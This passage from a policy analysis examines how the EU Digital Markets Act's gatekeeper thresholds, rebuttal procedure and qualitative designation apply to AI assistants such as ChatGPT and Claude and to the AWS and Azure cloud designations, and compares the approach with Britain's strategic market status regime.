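Much less is known about business users. OpenAI has not published a count that follows the DMA's definition. If ChatGPT is a search engine, it seems almost certain to meet the threshold of 10,000, because any useful web search covers far more European business websites than that. But the websites have to be in the search engine's own index, and a chatbot may get some of its results from another company's index. OpenAI could argue that those websites are its supplier's business users. I doubt this argument would succeed, but the annex does not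 settle the point.

If ChatGPT is a virtual assistant, OpenAI would need, in each of the three years, 10,000 developers established in the EU who had each offered an app or a connection for ChatGPT. Reaching that number could easily take longer than reaching 45 million end users did.

The choice of category could also lead to an earlier date. The published figures leave out people who used ChatGPT without searching the web. If the Commission treated the whole product as one service, end users might have passed 45 million in 2024, and the three years could be complete at the end of 2026. OpenAI publishes no EU figure for ChatGPT as a whole, so nobody outside the company can check this.

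### Anthropic

Anthropic passes the financial test. It was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Even a tenth of that would exceed the €75 billion threshold.

The test uses the average over a financial year, though, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the listing, confirms that there was no public market for its shares beforehand. The Commission would therefore need an estimate of fair value for most of 2026, but almost any estimate would put the average above the threshold. Even if Anthropic had been worthless until the day it listed and then stayed at $1.75 trillion until the end of December, its average for 2026 would be about $200 billion, more than twice the threshold. (Under Bruegel's proposal to use the median, the figure in this example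 would be zero.) Anthropic's turnover in the EU is irrelevant, because the company needs to meet only one of the two financial conditions.

The user test gives the opposite result. Anthropic calculated its average monthly users in the EU for the six months to 31 October 2025 and concluded that the number was "well below" 45 million, but gave no figure. It made this statement for the DSA, and notes in its transparency report that only some aspects of its chatbot, Claude.ai, fall under that law.

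The statement is also more than a year old. ChatGPT search grew from 11.2 million users to 120.4 million in less than a year, so Claude could have passed 45 million since then. Even so, Anthropic cannot meet the presumption before the end of 2028. The presumption requires three years above the threshold, and 2026 is the earliest year that could count because Claude was well below 45 million for most of 2025.

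The registration statement indicates that Anthropic is an undertaking of its own, not part of an existing gatekeeper. Amazon and Google, both gatekeepers, have invested heavily in Anthropic. An undertaking includes every company it controls, and control means being able to exercise decisive influence. According to the statement, a company set up by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, a trust elects most of the directors, and the shares held mainly by business partners carry no ordinary voting rights. A gatekeeper can therefore own a valuable stake in an AI company without bringing that company's services any closer to designation.

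The financial threshold seems to do little to separate the leading AI companies from each other. The result depends mostly on the user thresholds, which companies that sell to consumers under their own name meet more easily. If a hospital group runs its patient records on Claude, the hospitals depend on Anthropic, but their patients may not be counted as Claude users. The thresholds therefore seem likely to miss some risk-relevant power, and raising or lowering the number of users required would not fix this.

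### Is three years too long?

The three-year wait is strange in a law meant to act early, because AI changes quickly. The search feature that the DMA could reach through the presumption in 2028 did not exist at the start of 2024. If a market tips within eighteen months, the winner will be established before the three years are up. The legislators made a very similar complaint about competition law. In its impact assessment, the European Commission added that a market can tip because of its structure, without any particular misconduct.

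The case for waiting is that companies that succeed early are often not entrenched. The legislators took three years of very high user numbers as a sign that rivals find a position hard to contest, which a single good year does not show. The AI industry gives this view some support, since the names on lists of its leading companies have changed within about two years. A test based on one year's figures might have imposed lasting duties on companies that were about to lose their lead. ChatGPT's growth also supports waiting, since it shows that a newcomer can still win a very large audience in a business Google has led for two decades.

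I find the case for some waiting period convincing, but I'm less sure it should be the same for every service. Three years of users is also weaker evidence of entrenchment than it appears. Bing has kept its place on millions of computers but isn't widely seen as unassailable, while a chatbot that remembers a person's conversations might be hard to leave after one year. The Commission knows this, which is probably why meeting the thresholds creates only a presumption.

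The three-year requirement is also hard to apply to products that change quickly, because all three years must be for the same service, and the annex separates services by the purposes people use them for. A new name or model would not restart the count. But if an assistant that answered questions in 2026 mostly carries out tasks in 2028, its maker could argue that its new purpose makes it a new service and that the earlier years don't count.

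### Entrenchment in the near future

To address the problem of speed, the DMA also covers companies that will foreseeably become entrenched in the near future. No numerical threshold creates a presumption that a company meets this test, so the Commission has to show it in a market investigation, which it should try to finish within 12 months.

The recitals suggest looking for signs such as high growth relative to others, a very high market value, and a high ratio of a company's value to its profit. The leading AI companies would score highly on most of these measures. ChatGPT search had 54% more users in the EU in the six months to September 2026 than a year earlier. However, growth and a high valuation mainly show that investors, who are sometimes wrong, expect a company to become powerful.

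The duties are lighter to limit the damage if the forecast is wrong. The Commission can choose only from a short list, which includes letting users take their data elsewhere, giving other companies technical access to certain features, and not making it needlessly hard to quit the service. It may impose only what is necessary to stop the company from entrenching itself by unfair means. The list excludes the ban on ranking one's own products above rivals' and the duty to share search data.

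Frontier Economics raised a good objection to using this power. Most categories already have at least one established gatekeeper, so the "emerging" company will often be its most serious challenger, and regulating the challenger could protect the incumbent. In search, for example, Google declares 364 million monthly users in the EU, about twice as many as ChatGPT search. Imposing duties on OpenAI might leave Google safer than before, although Google's own duties would still be heavier. But if people are moving permanently from search engines to assistants, the challenger is the next gatekeeper, and this clause was meant to avoid waiting for proof. The disagreement is about whether one company will come to dominate the market for assistants. In its 2026 staff document, the European Commission saw economies of scale and network effects at several layers of the AI industry, while gatekeepers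 and their allies denied that AI shares the problematic structure of other digital services.

For ChatGPT, the clause may already have lost much of its value. If the Commission opened an investigation in January 2027 and kept to its 12 months, the duties would apply from about July 2028. That is only four months before the full set would apply under the presumption, if OpenAI has enough business users. Had the Commission opened the investigation in October 2025, when OpenAI reported 120.4 million users, the duties could have applied from the spring of 2027. The clause is useful only if the Commission decides early to use it, and the Commission spent most of the intervening period deciding what sort of service ChatGPT was under the DSA.

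### Counting people when software does the clicking

The DMA defines end users and business users as natural or legal persons, which means human beings and bodies such as companies. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, is neither, so the user to count is whoever the agent is working for.

If someone asks an assistant to book a hotel, it might search three booking sites and pay for a room on one of them. The person is clearly an end user of the assistant. They are probably also an end user of the site that took the booking, because anyone who concludes a transaction through such a site counts, and the annex allows one person to be a user of several services. It is less clear whether they are an end user of the other two sites, which the assistant searched but the person never saw and may not know exist.

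The practical problems are worse. If the agent isn't logged in, the site has to rely on IP addresses and cookies. Thousands of people's agents running from the same data centre might look like a handful of visitors, and one person's agent might look like hundreds if it opens a new session for every task. The annex makes each company responsible for avoiding both errors but contains no method for doing so when the visitor is a program.

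The count of business users could be wrong for a different reason, because each distinct business account counts as one user. Under a literal reading of the rule, a company that gave each of its 10,000 AI sales agents a separate account on a marketplace could by itself take that marketplace over the business threshold. The Commission would surely object, but the rule was written for accounts used by people.

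Even an accurate count of users might mislead a regulator. If most travellers came to book through assistants, the booking site would keep its users because it still processes the transactions, but the assistants would be choosing the hotels. The number of people using an assistant is also a poor measure of how much they have handed over to it. Someone who asks for a recipe once a month counts the same as someone whose agents run their finances, and a company with a hundred thousand agents at work can be a single end user. For a regulator worried about risk-relevant power, the number of decisions people delegate would be a better measure than the number of users.

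The Commission could do something about this without a new law. It can amend the annex's methods and indicators by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months, a period they can extend by another two. The Commission could use such an act to explain how a site should treat visits by agents, or when several accounts belong to one business. It could not use one to redefine users to include agents, or to replace the threshold of 45 million people with a number of delegated tasks, because those parts of the test are in the articles of the DMA.

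## How a company can rebut the presumption

A company that meets all the numerical thresholds can still argue that it isn't a gatekeeper, but it has the burden of proving that it fails at least one of the three criteria that the thresholds are meant to indicate. Under the law, a rebuttal is meant to succeed only in exceptional cases, but most have succeeded. According to the European Commission's staff document of April 2026, companies had submitted 15 rebuttals. The Commission accepted seven outright, rejected three and sent five to a market investigation.

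### What a company may argue

A company submits its arguments with its notification and must state which criterion each one concerns. The recitals rule out arguments about how to define the market and arguments about efficiencies. For example, Google could not avoid designation by arguing that its search engine competes with every website where people look things up, or that its size makes its results better.

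Any other argument must relate directly to the thresholds. The recitals give examples, such as how far a service exceeds the user thresholds and how important it is relative to the size of its category. In ByteDance's case over TikTok, the EU's General Court held that these are only examples and that arguments need not be in figures (*Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23*, 2024). For an entrenched position, the recitals' only example is the number of years a service has been above the thresholds. A company that meets the three-year threshold cannot succeed on that point, so if it could argue nothing else, it could never rebut the presumption.

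The arguments must "manifestly call into question" the presumption. ByteDance thought it should be enough to raise doubts. The Court disagreed and required "a high degree of plausibility". There are three possible outcomes:

1. If the arguments fall short, the Commission rejects them and designates the company without further investigation.
2. If they reach the standard, the Commission can open a market investigation, which it should try to finish within five months.
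3. If they already show clearly that the service fails one of the criteria, the Commission accepts them at once.

The third outcome does not appear in the article on rebuttals. Wolters Kluwer's *The Requisite Legal Standard of the DMA’s Designation Process* criticises the Commission for inventing it, along with a second, higher standard of proof, in its first decisions. The third outcome seems fairly harmless, since there is little point in spending five months on a question the evidence has already settled. But it probably gives competitors less chance to dispute what the company says about itself.

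### Why so many rebuttals succeeded

None of the five market investigations had led to a designation by April 2026, so 12 of the 15 rebuttals kept a service off the list. This doesn't show that the standard is low, because companies choose which services to defend and presumably leave out those with no chance of success.

The Commission has designated 23 services because they met the thresholds (the 22 in its first round and Booking.com). If each successful rebuttal concerned one service, another 12 met the thresholds but avoided designation. About a third of the services that the law presumed to be gateways would then be false positives in the Commission's own judgment. The Commission still considers the thresholds correctly set, partly because companies can rebut the presumption. That is a reasonable defence of the whole procedure, but it would not apply to a regulator who copied the thresholds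 without the rebuttal.

Gmail and Microsoft's Outlook.com are the clearest successes. The Commission accepted that they were not important gateways in their current form because email runs on open standards. A shop can email a Gmail user from an account with any provider, without Google's permission. By contrast, ByteDance confirmed in court that a business can reach people on TikTok only if it has an account there.

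Microsoft rebutted the presumption for its search engine Bing and its browser Edge because both were small relative to their main rivals. The General Court recounted that Microsoft had shown that Bing accounted for 3.6% of search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, and that Edge had 5.8% of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome. Frontier Economics had worried in 2022 that the thresholds would treat Bing like a dominant service, but the rebuttal procedure prevented this.

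Bing has 119 million monthly users in the EU, almost as many as the 125 million TikTok had in 2022. The Commission designated TikTok but not Bing, so a large audience evidently isn't enough for designation.

The Commission also investigated Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's advertising service but did not designate them. Apple notified it of Apple Ads and Apple Maps in November 2025, and it decided not to designate those either. Its staff document does not explain these four decisions. Some of the services were probably not designated because they are small relative to their competitors. Apple Maps, for example, competes with the much larger Google Maps.

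Relative size seems much like market share, even though companies may not argue about market definition. But the DMA's list of services determines in advance which services can be compared. ByteDance wanted to compare TikTok with video services such as YouTube, DailyMotion and Vimeo. The Court refused because the Commission had classified TikTok as a social network, and the video services belonged to another category. Some of the dispute about the market therefore moves to the earlier decision about what kind of service a product is.

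The successful cases also show that the Commission is testing for a narrow kind of power. Google holds years of private correspondence for a very large number of Gmail users and could seriously harm them by misusing it. But businesses can reach those users without going through Google, so the Commission was right under the DMA to accept Google's rebuttal. A regulator concerned with risk-relevant power might well have rejected it.

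### TikTok's case

ByteDance launched the current version of TikTok in the EU in August 2018. In its notification of July 2023, it argued that TikTok was a video-sharing platform, that it had not met the user thresholds for the required three years and that, even if it had, it was not a gatekeeper. The Commission rejected all three arguments two months later. Before the General Court, ByteDance accepted the Commission's classification of TikTok and the user figures, and disputed only the rejection of its rebuttal.

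ByteDance first argued that TikTok had little impact on the EU's internal market. ByteDance's EU turnover was below the €7.5 billion threshold, and it passed the financial test only because of its market value, which came mostly from China. The General Court replied that a company can use money it made in China to strengthen its position in Europe. But the court also found that the Commission was wrong to call the low turnover irrelevant. A company could in principle combine low turnover with other evidence to show that its presence in the EU was limited, but ByteDance's other evidence was too weak.

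ByteDance's second argument, that TikTok was not an important gateway, relied heavily on multi-homing. About 82% of TikTok's users also used Instagram, and 77% used Facebook. ByteDance inferred that users were not locked in to TikTok and that businesses could reach them elsewhere.

The Court rejected this inference for several reasons. People who use two services don't necessarily use them equally, and the Commission had found that people, especially the young, spent more time on TikTok than on other social networks. ByteDance had submitted figures on how many people used several networks, but not on how much they used each. Creators who post everywhere may also have built most of their audience in one place, which makes it hard to shift their main activity. Multi-homing is also normal among social networks, and ByteDance's data showed that more than 65% of the users of every network it examined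 also used two others. If that were enough to defeat the presumption, hardly any social network could be a gatekeeper, although the legislators had put social networks on the Act's list of core platform services.

The Court also interpreted dependence broadly. It is enough that a service is an important way for businesses to reach their customers, even if it is not the only one, and that businesses need an account to use it.

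ByteDance then argued that TikTok's position was not entrenched, because it was a challenger to the established platforms. Meta and Alphabet had copied its short videos with Reels and Shorts, which were growing faster than TikTok, and many users and advertisers had left. The Court answered that an entrenched position need not be "unassailable". At least as many new users had joined TikTok as had left, and within a few years it had reached about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram. TikTok may have been a challenger in 2018, but it could since have become a gatekeeper. Competition from Meta and Alphabet didn't help ByteDance's case either, because the DMA is meant above all to protect non-gatekeepers' ability to compete.

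This last point is persuasive, because a market in which three giants copy each other's products may still be closed to everyone else. But the Court treated Alphabet inconsistently, both times to ByteDance's disadvantage. It excluded YouTube when comparing sizes because YouTube was in a different category. It then described Alphabet as a gatekeeper in the same category as TikTok when discounting competition from Shorts, which is part of YouTube.

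The reasoning about growth is also weaker than it looks. TikTok's rising numbers were evidence that it was succeeding, but not that its users would find it hard to leave. Its rise also showed that a newcomer could still break into social media. The reasoning relied heavily on the same figures that created the presumption to uphold it. The recitals allow this, since they make the margin above the thresholds relevant, but it leaves a fast-growing company with few arguments for rebuttal.

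The Court dismissed ByteDance's case in July 2024, although it found two further mistakes by the Commission. The Commission had wrongly treated TikTok's advertising figures as irrelevant, and it had not let ByteDance respond to a finding that the company had an "ecosystem" of connected services. Neither mistake changed the outcome. The Court also refused to consider evidence that ByteDance had not submitted with its notification, including a calculation that TikTok had only 5–10% of the combined users of nine platforms.

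### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which heard the case on 12 May 2026. Its lawyer said 70–80% of TikTok users also used several other platforms (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission's lawyer replied that some groups of users might still depend on TikTok. ByteDance also argued that it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*).

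On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court but does not bind it, proposed dismissing ByteDance's appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi would keep the standard of a high degree of plausibility and require arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". The DMA says that the Commission "may" investigate when a company meets the standard, but in Biondi's view it must investigate before rejecting such arguments. The opinion covers only the grounds on which the Court asked for advice, and the Court had not yet ruled when Schrepel wrote.

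Schrepel objects that these rules are the reverse of those in abuse cases, where the authority bears the burden of proof and a company can bring new evidence to court. This is true, but the legislators largely intended it. If any serious doubt could rebut the presumption, the long investigations they wanted to avoid would return. The limit on new evidence is harder to defend, because a company has to anticipate the Commission's objections before it has seen the decision. ByteDance did, however, have at least four meetings with officials before it notified.

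### What an AI company could argue

Suppose OpenAI has to notify the Commission about ChatGPT's search function in early 2028. It could argue that most of its users also use Gemini or Claude. The Court's answer to ByteDance would apply almost unchanged, particularly if using several AI assistants turns out to be normal. OpenAI would need evidence of how people divide their time and tasks among assistants, and of how easily they switch between them.

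OpenAI could also point to how quickly the group of leading AI companies has changed. The Court would probably ask whether ChatGPT itself was losing ground, since it matters little that some customers leave while more arrive. A real fall in ChatGPT's use, with users moving to an independent rival, would be much better evidence than anything ByteDance had. A list of new competitors would not be enough. The Court noted that ByteDance's chart of when TikTok's imitators launched did not show their size.

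Which rival gains the users could matter too. Google is already a gatekeeper for search engines, so if the Commission treats ChatGPT as a search engine, losing users to Google would do little to show that ChatGPT's position is contestable. Losing them to Google's Gemini might count in OpenAI's favour if ChatGPT were instead treated as a virtual assistant, a category with no gatekeeper yet.

A company could also point to its relative size, but this argument depends on how size is measured. ChatGPT search has about half as many EU users as Google Search, roughly the ratio between TikTok and Facebook that the Court found significant. By number of searches, ChatGPT might look much smaller. Bing has a third as many users as Google Search by their latest declarations, yet Microsoft persuaded the Commission that Bing was 25 times smaller. The recitals do not specify which measure applies. OpenAI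 would presumably choose searches, and the Commission could reply that a fast-growing service will not stay small.

OpenAI might instead try to prevent the presumption from arising by arguing that ChatGPT is several services, each with fewer users. Apple argued that the App Store was a different service on each kind of device, but the General Court rejected this in July 2026 because every version connects app developers with users (Xinhua, 2026, *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act*). The same reasoning would defeat an attempt to separate ChatGPT on phones from ChatGPT on laptops. Whether it would also defeat an attempt to separate searching from programming is less clear, because they have different purposes. Wolters Kluwer found that the Commission had no workable measure of a service's purpose and did not apply the idea consistently.

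The best argument for many AI companies is probably that their service is not a gateway, which worked for email. A bank that builds its helpline on Claude reaches its customers through its own website and app. Anthropic doesn't stand between them the way TikTok stands between a business and its audience. The Commission might have to accept this argument even if the bank could not operate for a day without the model. The argument is weaker for ChatGPT, especially since OpenAI decided to open it to advertisers in Europe.

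### How gatekeeper status ends

The Commission can reconsider a designation at any time if the facts have changed substantially, or if it relied on incomplete or wrong information. It must also review, at least every three years, whether each gatekeeper still meets the criteria. A gatekeeper's duties continue during the review. For the companies designated in September 2023, the first review was due in 2026. The Commission named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft in its plans for that year, but not ByteDance, which it had designated on the same day.

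The Commission removed Facebook Marketplace from the list of designated services in April 2025 after finding that it had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. Meta had taken steps to limit commercial selling there. Private buyers and sellers count as end users, so Marketplace could leave the list without becoming less popular with the public. Meta remained a gatekeeper for its other listed services.

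If the Commission treated an AI assistant as a virtual assistant under the Act, its provider might also be able to stay below the business-user threshold by admitting fewer than 10,000 developers from the EU, however many end users the product had. The Commission could then designate the provider only after a market investigation.

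## Designating a service that misses the thresholds

Under Article 3(8) of the DMA, the Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for a service that misses the numerical thresholds if a market investigation shows that the company meets the three underlying criteria. The burden of proof is then on the Commission. It used this route, called qualitative designation, for Apple's tablet operating system in 2024 and the EU's two largest cloud services in December 2026.

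### What the Commission weighs

The Commission considers some or all of these factors, as far as each is relevant:

- the company's size, including its turnover, market value, operations and position
- how many businesses use the service to reach end users, and how many end users it has
- network effects and advantages that come from data
- economies of scale and scope, including those from activities outside the EU
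- lock-in, which covers switching costs and the habits that stop people from leaving or using a second provider
- whether the company is a conglomerate or owns several stages of the supply chain, so that it can subsidise one business from another or combine their data
- other structural features of the business or service

The law does not specify how much weight each factor carries or what combination is enough for designation. The Commission must also consider foreseeable developments, such as a planned merger. The test is still structural because none of the factors concerns wrongdoing, although a company's own choices may have produced some of them. For example, a high fee for leaving is a switching cost whether or not charging it was an abuse.

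In principle, this is a better test than the thresholds, because lock-in is close to what people usually mean by "entrenched". It also removes the three-year wait. ChatGPT's search function cannot meet the presumption before the end of 2027, but the Commission could investigate it now and impose the full set of duties. To do that, the Commission would have to prove that ChatGPT is already entrenched, which is harder than forecasting that it will be. Anthropic reported far too few EU users to meet the thresholds, so qualitative designation is probably the only realistic route for it for years. Article 3(8) relaxes only the numerical thresholds, so the service must still be one of the ten kinds on the DMA's list.

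### Apple's iPadOS

The Commission first used this route to designate iPadOS, which had narrowly missed the threshold for end users. It opened the investigation on 5 September 2023, the day it designated Apple's phone operating system, and designated iPadOS on 29 April 2024, just under eight months later. iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users, and the Commission expected its number of end users to rise.

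The Commission found that both iPad owners and app developers were locked in to iPadOS. Apple's other products and services discouraged owners from switching to another system. Developers could not easily leave because iPadOS had a large and commercially attractive group of customers and was particularly important for some uses, such as games.

iPadOS was a fairly easy case. Any fixed threshold will have services just below it, and Apple already had a gatekeeper's duties for very similar software on the iPhone. If the Commission had waited for iPadOS to pass the end-user threshold, the presumption would have taken three more years to apply.

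### Why the largest cloud services had too few users

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet. They are the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU, yet neither met the user thresholds. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that most of their business comes through enterprise contracts, which makes individual users hard to count.

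The DMA's annex defines an end user of a cloud service as someone who used it during the month in return for some form of payment. If a streaming company keeps its films on AWS, the company pays Amazon, but its viewers pay only the streaming company. Millions of people can therefore depend on AWS without counting as its end users.

Paying customers are mostly organisations. If each organisation counts as one user, a hospital group with 20,000 employees adds only one. The EU has a little over 30 million businesses, so a cloud provider that sold only to businesses could not reach 45 million end users even if it sold to all of them. Counting each employee who logs in would give a much higher figure, but a provider may not know how many people use its service under each contract.

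Counting people seems to have been the wrong measure for cloud computing, though it makes sense for a social network or a search engine. iPadOS missed the threshold by a small margin that might have closed by itself, but AWS could have become far more important to Europe's economy and still missed it. Companies that sell AI models to other businesses could also become far more important without reaching it.

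### From investigation to designation

The Commission opened investigations on 18 November 2025 into whether AWS and Azure were important gateways between businesses and consumers despite missing the thresholds (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). It opened a third investigation the same day into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing. The third is still running. Staff from the Dutch competition authority worked on all three as part of a joint team.

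On 25 June 2026 the Commission told both companies that it expected to designate them. The reasons in the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) follow the three criteria:

1. **Impact on the internal market.** Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers for other services, which the Commission took as proof of their impact.
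2. **Important gateway.** Both services had significant turnover, and their capacity and investment seemed to have grown well beyond their competitors'. They had very large user bases, and customers appeared to face lock-in and high switching costs.
3. **Entrenched and durable position.** Both had led the market for many years.

The final decisions of 8 December 2026 confirmed these findings. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* adds that businesses in travel, healthcare, finance and retail need AWS and Azure to run digital services for consumers. The two had held a durable leading position for "nearly two decades", and proprietary technical features made it hard for customers to leave.

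Proprietary features create lock-in gradually. A clinic might begin by renting ordinary servers, which many companies offer, and later add a database that only AWS sells and build its appointment system around it. To switch, even to a cheaper provider, the clinic would then have to rewrite part of that system, move years of records and retrain its staff. A typical customer ends up using more of these features when a cloud service has more of them.

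This is better evidence of entrenchment than the length of the companies' lead, because a company can lead for a long time by continuing to have the best product. "Nearly two decades" also overstates Azure's lead, since Azure went on sale in 2010 and cannot have led the market from its first day. Even a ten-year lead would far exceed the three years that create the presumption, so the Commission did not need the phrase.

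### AI as a reason for designation

The Commission gave AI as one of its reasons at both stages. In June it found that the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". AI was increasing demand for cloud services, and AWS and Azure appeared to keep a large share of that new demand. In December the Commission concluded that heavy investment in AI was reinforcing their position.

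The European Commission did not name the partners in its June announcement, but Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. These stakes can help show that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services are gateways, though they don't bring Anthropic or OpenAI closer to designation.

The mechanism is plausible, since a bank that already keeps its records on Azure will probably run AI on them there because moving them is expensive. Growth in AI then goes largely to the provider that already holds the data. But if customers now choose a cloud provider for its AI tools, a smaller provider with better tools has a new way to win them. Microsoft makes a version of this argument when it says Google is growing faster than either designated company.

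Both effects could be real. A new company choosing its first provider is open to offers from all of them, unlike a customer with fifteen years of software on AWS. The evidence needed is how much AI work existing customers place with a second provider and how much of their other work follows it. The June announcement contains no figures on either.

The designations cover cloud services but not the AI companies whose models are sold through them, which could have odd results. Amazon sells access to Claude through AWS. If that access counts as part of the designated service, a hospital that uses Claude through AWS is buying it from a gatekeeper for that service, while a hospital that buys the same model directly from Anthropic is not.

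### Is a cloud service a gateway?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, argues that cloud computing does not belong under the DMA. It says that other businesses do not rely on cloud services to reach European consumers, so the Commission should use Article 102 if it has evidence of harm.

This argument has some merit, because "gateway" is an awkward word for a service that a business's customers never see. Booking.com brings hotels guests who might otherwise never have heard of them. A hotel's website may run on AWS, but guests find the website by other means and usually don't know who hosts it.

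However, the legislators listed cloud computing as a core platform service. That entry would have little effect if hosting a business's services could never make a company a gateway. The Commission's reading avoids that result. A business that cannot run its app cannot reach its users, no matter who introduced them.

This reading weakens what looked like the best defence for AI companies that sell to businesses, that they do not stand between a business and its customers. The Commission designated AWS even though AWS does not do so either. If the Commission treated paid access to a model as cloud computing, Anthropic would need a different argument.

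An AI provider's best argument against designation would probably be about how easily customers can switch. Open standards kept Gmail off the list, whereas the Commission designated AWS partly because proprietary features make it hard for customers to leave. A developer can often switch software to another company's model with modest changes, though the new model may behave differently and the whole product needs testing again. The amount of work switching takes in practice would matter more than whether a bank's customers know which model they are talking to.

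### Amazon's appeal

*Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon will challenge its designation in court. A spokesperson called the designation wrong on the facts and the law, according to *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026). Andrew DeVore, one of Amazon's senior lawyers, wrote that it could deter investment in infrastructure, slow access to cloud and AI services, and raise costs for European organisations.

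DeVore's warnings may turn out to be right, but they are about whether designation is good policy, and none of the three criteria includes its effect on costs. The claim about the facts is more promising in court. ByteDance had to overcome a presumption, whereas Amazon can attack the evidence the Commission used to try to prove its case. This advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because EU judges tend to allow the Commission some room in complex economic assessments.

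Challenging a designation in court does not by itself suspend the duties. Appeals can also take years. The Court of Justice heard ByteDance's appeal more than two and a half years after the company's designation.

### Google Cloud and the investigations nobody opens

Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud. According to Faisal, its spokesperson said that designating Microsoft and AWS while ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini could distort competition.

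This argument is a weak defence of Microsoft. If Google Cloud is also an important gateway, the Commission has wrongly left it out, but Azure is still a gateway. The argument is more serious as a criticism of the Commission, because Google could keep using contract terms and technical barriers that its two larger rivals have to give up.

On the other side of the debate, campaigners against monopoly power also want an investigation. The Open Markets Institute Europe's *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers* cites Google Cloud's market power and its place within Alphabet's wider business.

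According to Stanciuc, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together hold more than 70% of the European market, and European providers hold about 15%. Kirkwood gives worldwide shares of about 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google Cloud, which makes Google Cloud about half the size of AWS. On relative size alone, Google Cloud looks more like TikTok, which the Commission designated, than like Bing, which it did not.

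Google Cloud's shorter record as a market leader counts against designating it, and so might evidence that its customers find it easier to leave. A British competition inquiry into cloud services made a similar distinction in July 2025, when it recommended that the regulator prioritise investigating AWS and Microsoft under the country's new digital markets law. It left out Google, whose share of the British market was much smaller. The Commission may well have been right to start with the two largest providers, but Google is already a gatekeeper for several other services, so it would be odd to protect its cloud business as a vulnerable newcomer.

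The larger difficulty is that the Commission has not investigated Google Cloud, so it has not had to defend a finding on it. Companies do not have to notify the Commission of services that miss the thresholds, and the Commission chooses which to investigate. Its investigations of iPadOS, AWS and Azure all ended in designation, but none of the five it opened after rebuttals had done so by April 2026. This is probably because companies prompt the rebuttal cases, while the Commission starts the others itself, presumably when it already expects to succeed.

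This makes false negatives hard to detect. The DMA's one check is that three or more member states can request an investigation if they have reasonable grounds to think a company should be designated a gatekeeper. The Commission must examine the request within four months and publish the result. Competitors and customers can send information but have no right to an answer.

If the Commission's account of AWS and Azure is correct, they were false negatives for years. They had led the market for well over a decade when the DMA began to apply in May 2023. The Commission could have investigated them then but waited another two and a half years.

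In the meantime, a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing, according to Kirkwood. The Open Markets Institute Europe cited it as a reason to give customers more choice. The outage shows how much harm can follow when services fail at a company that few ordinary people deal with directly, and counting end users is a poor way to find such companies. It does not prove that customers are locked in, since any provider can fail.

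### The cost of doing without a number

The cloud investigations took twelve months and three weeks. The Commission is supposed to aim for preliminary findings within six months and a conclusion within twelve, but the preliminary findings took about seven months. Amazon and Microsoft then have six months to comply, so their duties begin in June 2027, almost nineteen months after the investigations opened.

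Qualitative designation is slow for AI. If the Commission opened an investigation into ChatGPT's search function in January 2027 and worked at the same pace, the full duties would start in late July 2028. Waiting for the presumption to apply would delay them only until about November 2028. To save much time, the Commission would have to begin qualitative designation early in a service's growth, when the evidence of entrenchment is weakest.

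This route is still quicker than many abuse cases and can reach companies that fall below the thresholds, but it gives officials discretion because the factors they consider are unweighted. A company cannot use its own records to tell roughly where it stands, as it can with a threshold, and two careful officials might reach different conclusions from the same file.

Discretion also makes a decision easier to attack as political. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains of "inconsistent treatment of American companies". The omission of Google, another American company, does not fit that charge well, but the Commission cannot point to a figure that Amazon and Microsoft passed and Google did not.

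### Britain's strategic market status

Britain and Germany have relied on judgment from the start. Their tests also differ from the DMA's in what they cover and how they use numbers.

| | DMA presumption | DMA Article 3(8) | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority designates | A company, for a listed service | A company, for a listed service | A company, for a digital activity that the regulator defines | A whole company |
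| Role of numbers | They create the presumption | User numbers are one factor | A minimum turnover | No fixed thresholds |
| Time to decide | 45 working days | About 12 months, as a target | 9 months, with limited extensions | No fixed deadline |
| Duration | Review at least every 3 years | Review at least every 3 years | 5 years | 5 years |

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" for a digital activity if the company has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance. Its position can be strategically significant because of its size, the number of other businesses that use its service, or its ability to extend its power into other activities or strongly influence how other companies behave. The company must also have turnover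 of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the United Kingdom. This threshold excludes smaller companies but creates no presumption that larger ones qualify.

The CMA has to look at least five years ahead and assess whether market power would last if it did nothing, taking account of changes it can foresee. The DMA's presumption is based mostly on user numbers from the past three years. A forward-looking test suits AI better in one respect, since a company that dominated last year may be about to lose its lead. But it also requires the CMA to forecast five years of a market that can change considerably within a year.

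The CMA had to make such a forecast in its first case, on Google's search business. It opened the investigation in January 2025 and designated Google on 10 October 2025. More than 90% of general searches in the United Kingdom took place on Google. The CMA concluded that competition from AI assistants such as ChatGPT was unlikely to remove Google's market power over the forecast period.

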